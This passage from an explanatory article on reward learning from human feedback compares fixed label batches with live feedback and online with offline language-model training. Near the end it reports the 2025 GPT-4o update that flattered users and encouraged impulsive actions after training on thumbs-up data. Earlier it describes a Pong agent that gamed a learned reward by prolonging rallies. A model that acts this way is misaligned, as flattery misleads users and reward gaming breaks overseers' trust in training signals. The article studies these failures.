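in some cases, where β is the number that multiplies value differences (5 in the example). With β = 5, the bound is 2.5, so even the best method may achieve only 39% of the possible average value. With β = 10, it is 5.0. More reliable choices make the bound worse because they reveal less about strength. Someone who always picks the better answer looks the same whether the difference is small or large.

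Standard RLHF can do worse than this bound. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β, and can grow exponentially when training limits how far the language model may move from the original. If the pairs that people compare aren't drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has the lowest possible worst-case distortion. It would still choose B in the example, because B wins the vote.

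These bounds describe the worst case, and the loss on real users could be much smaller. They also assume that only comparisons are collected. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) considers asking people whether each preference is strong or weak as well, which is easier for them than giving a number. If "strong" means a difference of at least 0.5, then 30% of users in the example report a strong preference for A and nobody reports one for B. These answers show a difference in strength that the vote doesn't record, provided that people mean roughly the same thing by "strong".

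## Fixed batches of labels compared with live feedback

People can only judge behaviour that they see, so a policy trained on a fixed batch of labels may later do things that nobody has judged. Live feedback reduces this problem, but its labels are harder to check and reuse, and they can introduce their own biases.

### Batches, rounds and real-time feedback

The crowd labels that Yuan and colleagues collected form a single fixed batch, whereas Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training. While the policy produced new runs, contractors compared clips from them and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The researchers halved the rate of label requests each time the agent's total experience doubled. On this schedule, each doubling gets about the same number of labels, so the agent has a usable reward early and some labels remain for situations it meets later.

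Labels can be collected in rounds without recording new behaviour. A program can pick a few clips from a fixed set of recordings for people to label, train a reward model on the labels, and use that model to pick the next few. This is still offline collection, because the labels never change the agent's recorded behaviour.

In real-time feedback, a trainer watches the agent act and signals "good" or "bad" for individual steps, and the agent learns from each signal almost at once. The best-known methods of this kind are TAMER (2009) and COACH (2017). TAMER trains a model to predict the trainer's feedback for each action, then picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. COACH assumes that the feedback depends on the agent's current behavior, so it treats each signal as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice in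 that situation.

Suppose a robot can step over a cable, which is worth 5, or trip on it, which is worth 2. If it does each half the time, its average is 3.5, so stepping over has an advantage of 1.5 over the average. Once the robot steps over the cable 90% of the time, the average is 4.7 and the advantage falls to 0.3. A trainer who responds to the advantage will praise the step warmly at first and very little later.

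Labels that depend on the agent's current policy are hard to reuse later. A file of old feedback could contain both 1.5 and 0.3 for the same action, and a reward model trained on it would predict a value in between. COACH avoids this problem by using each piece of feedback to adjust the policy that prompted it. But the agent then learns only while someone is watching, which Christiano and colleagues considered infeasible for Atari games.

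### What a fixed batch makes possible

With a fixed batch, researchers can train as many reward models and policies as they like on the same labels, as several teams have done with Uni-RLHF's labels. Live labels are much harder to reuse because each new run produces different behaviour for people to judge. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, while the results with scripted labels average three or five runs. Five runs with human feedback would have needed five sets of labels, and a set of 5,000 took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

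Annotators can also work on a fixed batch at any time and speed, whereas in live training their pace affects what they see. If a contractor gives hundreds of labels in one sitting and none for the next few hours, the labels cover only a narrow stretch of the agent's progress. One of Christiano and colleagues' contractors departed from the usual schedule, and the hopper this person was training improved unevenly. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer scripted labels. The researchers suggest that human error, disagreement between contractors and uneven pace may explain the gap.

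Labels are also easier to check in a fixed batch. Uni-RLHF's filters removed careless work before any reward model trained on it, and researchers who suspect that errors remain can later apply statistical methods that model how the errors arose. If researchers discover a careless annotator halfway through a live run, they can delete that person's labels and retrain the reward model, but the policy has already learned from those labels and produced the clips that other annotators judged in the meantime. To undo the damage completely, researchers have to go back to an earlier copy of the agent.

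### A reward model that is wrong outside its data

Suppose a walker goes faster the further it leans forward, until it leans too far and falls. The recorded clips contain leans of up to 10 degrees. A simple reward model trained on comparisons of these clips learns that each degree of lean adds 0.2 to the return.

| Lean | In the recordings | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Yes | 0 | 0 |
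| 5° | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 20° | No | −5 | 4 |

The model ranks every recorded pair correctly, so it would score perfectly on held-out comparisons. A policy trained in the simulator to maximise the predicted return will lean 20 degrees and fall over. In live training, an annotator would soon compare a 20-degree clip with a 10-degree one. The model would give the clip of the falling robot an 88% chance of being preferred. When the annotator picked the other clip, the loss would be 2.13, and training would start to lower the reward for steep leans.

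How much the reward error matters depends on how the policy is trained. Offline algorithms avoid actions that the recordings don't cover, which is also why they sometimes succeed with plainly wrong rewards. An offline policy would therefore probably keep to leans of about 10 degrees and never reach the part of the scale where the reward is wrong. The error matters most when the labels are fixed but the policy can try new actions, as in most language model training.

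### Removing the live labels

Christiano and colleagues tested that combination by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, then letting the agent keep learning in the simulator without further labels. A script supplied the labels, 700 for each robot task and usually 5,500 for each Atari game, so human error did not affect the results.

The results were poor, and some of the behaviour was bizarre. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. According to the researchers, the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the agent encountered new situations as it learned. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model trained on those clips would mainly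 penalise losing, which an agent can avoid by prolonging the rally.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback generally has to be collected throughout training. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because it combined a policy that was free to explore with a batch of labels on only an inexperienced agent's behaviour. Uni-RLHF's recordings mostly came from moderate or skilled behaviour, and its policies were trained offline, so they could not explore. On many tasks, they did nearly as well as policies trained on the hand-written reward. Using a batch that includes skilled behaviour, and an algorithm that stays close to the behaviour in the batch, avoids much of the problem with fixed labels.

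A fixed batch of labels won't help if the recordings don't contain the desired behaviour, because nobody can express a preference for a front flip when every clip shows walking. Yuan and colleagues used Uni-RLHF's live mode to teach a simulated walker repeated front flips with 200 human comparisons. For the first 20,000 steps, the agent explored with an internal reward for variety, so that the early clips would differ enough to be worth comparing. After that, software queued 20 random pairs of clips for comparison every 10,000 steps. After every 50 new labels, it retrained the reward model and recalculated the rewards for all the stored experience.

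Training continued while items in the queue waited for labels, so neither the annotators nor the agent had to stop for the other. This makes live labelling somewhat less awkward, but a slow annotator may be judging behaviour that the agent no longer shows. The only evidence for the flips is a set of example runs, without a success rate or a comparison with another method.

### Choosing which clips people see

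Offline and live projects both have far more behaviour than people can label. A program can pick pairs at random, pick those on which copies of the reward model disagree, or pick those for which the model's prediction is least certain, as measured by entropy.

Entropy and disagreement can rate the same pair of clips differently. If three copies all predict a 50% chance that the first clip wins, entropy is at its highest, but the clips may be equally good, in which case one more label would add little information. If the copies predict 10%, 50% and 90%, their average is also 50%, but at least two of them must be badly wrong, and a label helps to show which.

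Yuan and colleagues compared the three methods offline, collecting new crowd labels for each. Random choice selected all 100 pairs at once. The other two began with 20 random pairs, trained the reward models, and then picked 40 more pairs in each of two rounds. The table gives the final scores and standard deviations for policies trained with IQL.

| Task | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
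| Four-legged robot in a maze | 47.0 ± 11.9 | 64.4 ± 6.6 | 62.7 ± 7.5 |
| Hopper, mixed recordings | 42.8 ± 5.3 | 63.3 ± 8.6 | 44.5 ± 6.8 |

The maze row may contain an error. Its entropy result is identical, including the standard deviation, to the one the paper lists for the same algorithm trained on all the crowd labels, and its random result is identical to one for a different algorithm, CQL. The hopper results have no such overlap. On hopper, disagreement beat random choice by about 3.5 times the standard error, though with only three runs per method, and entropy barely helped.

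In live training, selecting clips by disagreement can favor ones that are informative about the reward but irrelevant to the agent. Most live methods draw clips from all of the agent's stored experience. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. Clips selected at random or by disagreement tended to come from places that the current policy no longer visited. The labels improved the reward model in those places, but the agent needed guidance in the places it was currently visiting.

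The problem grows as experience accumulates. If the store holds 1,000 runs of equal length and only the last 10 resemble the current policy's behaviour, a random clip has a 1% chance of showing that behaviour. In 100 comparisons, about two of the 200 clips would show it.

Hu and colleagues address this by drawing clips only from the most recent runs, usually the last 10. Their method, QPA, also takes half of the policy's training data from those runs and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter ones. They tested it with scripted labels on six walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. With the same number of labels, it beat two established methods, PEBBLE and SURF, on all six walking and running tasks. The other two changes produced part of that gain, but choosing recent clips also contributed. Results got worse when the researchers drew 20% or 50% of the clips from all stored runs.

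A reward model trained this way can be poor overall but still useful. In the square, the learned reward differed from the true one but discouraged detours more strongly. With more labels spread throughout training, agents using QPA often learned faster than agents given the true reward.

Asking only about the agent's current behavior has drawbacks. As an example of a wasted question, Hu and colleagues describe a robot that is learning to pick up blocks while its overseer is asked about clips in which the robot might hurt someone. The answer doesn't help the robot learn to grasp, but on a real robot, people would want the reward model to penalize injuries before the policy first risks one. Labels that closely follow one agent's progress may also be less useful for training another agent, which will make different mistakes.

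This may also explain why disagreement helped on Uni-RLHF's hopper task. An offline policy learns from the entire fixed dataset, so an informative clip from any part of it is likely to be relevant.

### Online and offline training of language models

In research on language models, "online" usually means that the model writes new answers during training, whether or not people label them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same fixed set of preference labels. The offline method trained the language model directly on the labelled pairs. The online method first trained a preference model on those pairs. The language model then wrote two new answers to each prompt, the preference model, rather than a person, picked the better one, and the language model trained on the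 result.

Both methods used the same loss. A much larger preference model, with 11 billion parameters, replaced human judges in relabelling the original data and evaluating the final answers. When language models had moved equally far from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence, online training generally did better. Its best results were also higher on all four datasets. The advantage was largest for summaries and helpful answers.

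This result may seem odd, because the preference model contains no information beyond the labels that the offline method also had. One possible explanation is that online training covers a greater variety of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved everything the online run had produced, shuffled it, and gave it to the offline method as a fixed dataset. Training on this data in its original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but the shuffled version was little better than the original offline data on most tasks.

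The order of the data therefore mattered. A language model seems to learn most from an answer pair while it might still write those answers itself. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to match the model's current answers perfectly.

Coverage explained more of the gap in some conditions. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, training on the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. It also matched online training with a simpler loss that trains the model to imitate the winning answer and leaves out the losing one. As the language models got larger, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank on two of three tasks. The gap between online and ordinary offline training also shrank, but more slowly.

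Tang and colleagues also tested a batch in which both answers in each pair came from the final online model, which wrote far better answers than the starting model. The large preference model labeled the pairs. Offline training on this batch barely improved the starting model. Batches worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. A developer who can collect only one batch of labels should therefore use answers from the model about to be trained, even if another model writes better ones.

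The language models trained online wrote better answers than those trained offline, but were worse at predicting which answer in the original pairs was better. The offline models were right 60 to 70% of the time and the online models slightly less than half the time, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown the advantage of online training.

### Why coverage matters more offline

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the two approaches need different amounts of coverage. They measure it by the largest ratio between the probability that a new policy π gives an answer and the probability that the original policy gives it:

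C = max π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the labelled answers come from the original policy π_ref. If the original writes a certain answer 0.1% of the time and the new policy writes it 50% of the time, C is at least 500. If the original never writes it, C is infinite.

When the learned reward has an average squared error of ε on the original policy's answers, the new policy falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times C√ε. With ε = 0.01, C√ε is 0.2 for C = 2 and 50 for C = 500. Offline methods such as DPO need C to be limited for every policy that training might produce. Online methods need this only for policies fairly close to the original, because a penalty keeps the new policy near it.

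Song and colleagues use an example with three possible answers to show what can go wrong. In one case that fits their example, the original policy gives answers 1 and 2 equally often and never gives answer 3, so no label involves answer 3. The best policy would give answer 1 in 60% of cases and answer 2 in 40%.

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | 0% |
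| Best | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Also possible after DPO | 54.3% | 36.2% | 9.5% |

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between answers 1 and 2, so it is the same for the best policy and the one in the last row, which both have a ratio of 1.5. Yet almost 10% of the time, the last policy gives answer 3, which nobody has judged. The rewards that DPO implies for answers 1 and 2 are each only 0.1 too low. An online method would generate answer 3 about once in ten attempts and receive an infinite penalty, since the original never gives that answer. DPO calculates everything from the recorded answers, so answer 3 never enters the calculation.

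Real language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so the penalty would be very large instead of infinite. The guarantee for online training is also limited, because it assumes that the reward model's scores stay within a fixed range, and because a policy can stay close to the original on average while making one rare answer vastly more likely.

Song and colleagues used this analysis to design a compromise called HyPO. It trains on the fixed labels with DPO, but also has the current model write new answers, which need no labels, and uses them to penalise the model for moving too far from the original. The table compares HyPO with DPO on summaries and general chat.

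| Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4-billion-parameter model: win rate judged by GPT-4 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 2.8-billion-parameter model: win rate judged by GPT-4 | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| The same 2.8-billion-parameter model: distance from the original | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat, 8-billion-parameter model: AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| The same chat model: MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

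HyPO did better throughout, though its MT-Bench score of 8.10 only matched the chat model's score before this training. Full online training still had higher win rates on summaries. Some of the advantage of online training evidently comes from correcting what the model writes, even without new information about what people want.

The theory is compatible with Tang and colleagues' shuffled data. That dataset covered the answers an online model had produced during training, but an offline model could still drift towards answers outside it. Both studies used models of at most 11 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading ones, so the size of the gap may differ now.

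Neither study tested fresh human labels, but Tang and colleagues found that the preference model became less accurate as the language model moved away from the original data. Online training can therefore outperform offline training even while its reward becomes less accurate. New labels on the language model's latest answers could correct this if they measure what the developer wants.

### When users supply the labels

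ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons provide an enormous number of labels on a model's current behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI used these labels in training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

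The update added a reward based on the thumbs data to several existing ones. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company doesn't give the weights, but suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if the two scores are added with equal weight, the flattering answer gets 1.5 and the honest one 1.4.

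| Weights (primary, thumbs) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Neither signal changed between the two rows, and each may be useful by itself. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a good sign that something went wrong. But people click right after reading an answer, when praise feels pleasant and bad advice hasn't yet had results. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

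The checks before launch shared this weakness. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used ChatGPT. These results looked good, as did the automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it. Bansal and colleagues had found that a reward model looks better when the evaluation uses the same format as its training labels. OpenAI's checks had a similar overlap, since user approval helped both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked.

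The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Paid annotators can favour flattery too, so a fixed batch might have had the same problem. But a developer can search a batch for flattering answers that won, and correct or remove those labels before training. Live data also helped end the episode. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong.

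### Formats for batches and for live training

Ratings gain the most from a fixed batch because researchers can shuffle the clips, so any drift in a rater's standards affects skilled and clumsy behaviour alike instead of hiding the agent's progress. Raters can also look through the whole range of clips before they start. Kharyal and colleagues' R4 worked with scripted ratings in both fixed-batch and live training, and the rating classes changed during live training.

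Prices raise a similar problem. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which is simple once all the amounts have been collected. During live training, the differences between clips may shrink as the agent's behavior stabilizes, so a scale based on the early amounts would no longer fit the later ones.

Comparisons depend less on annotators keeping a steady standard, so they suit both fixed batches and live feedback. Comparisons can also be used to reward small improvements long before the agent succeeds. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it learns little from the game's score. Christiano and colleagues' human annotators tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their live comparisons outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score.

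Labels for attributes such as stride length take a lot of work to collect but can be reused for many targets, so they are well suited to a fixed batch. However, the batch won't include examples of strides longer than those recorded. Keypoints need recorded runs, because a viewer often can't tell that a turn was decisive until the run is over. Annotators can draw boxes around objects either in a fixed batch or during live feedback. A saliency predictor can learn from a handful of marked frames, so when the agent reaches a new kind of scene, someone can mark a few more without starting again.
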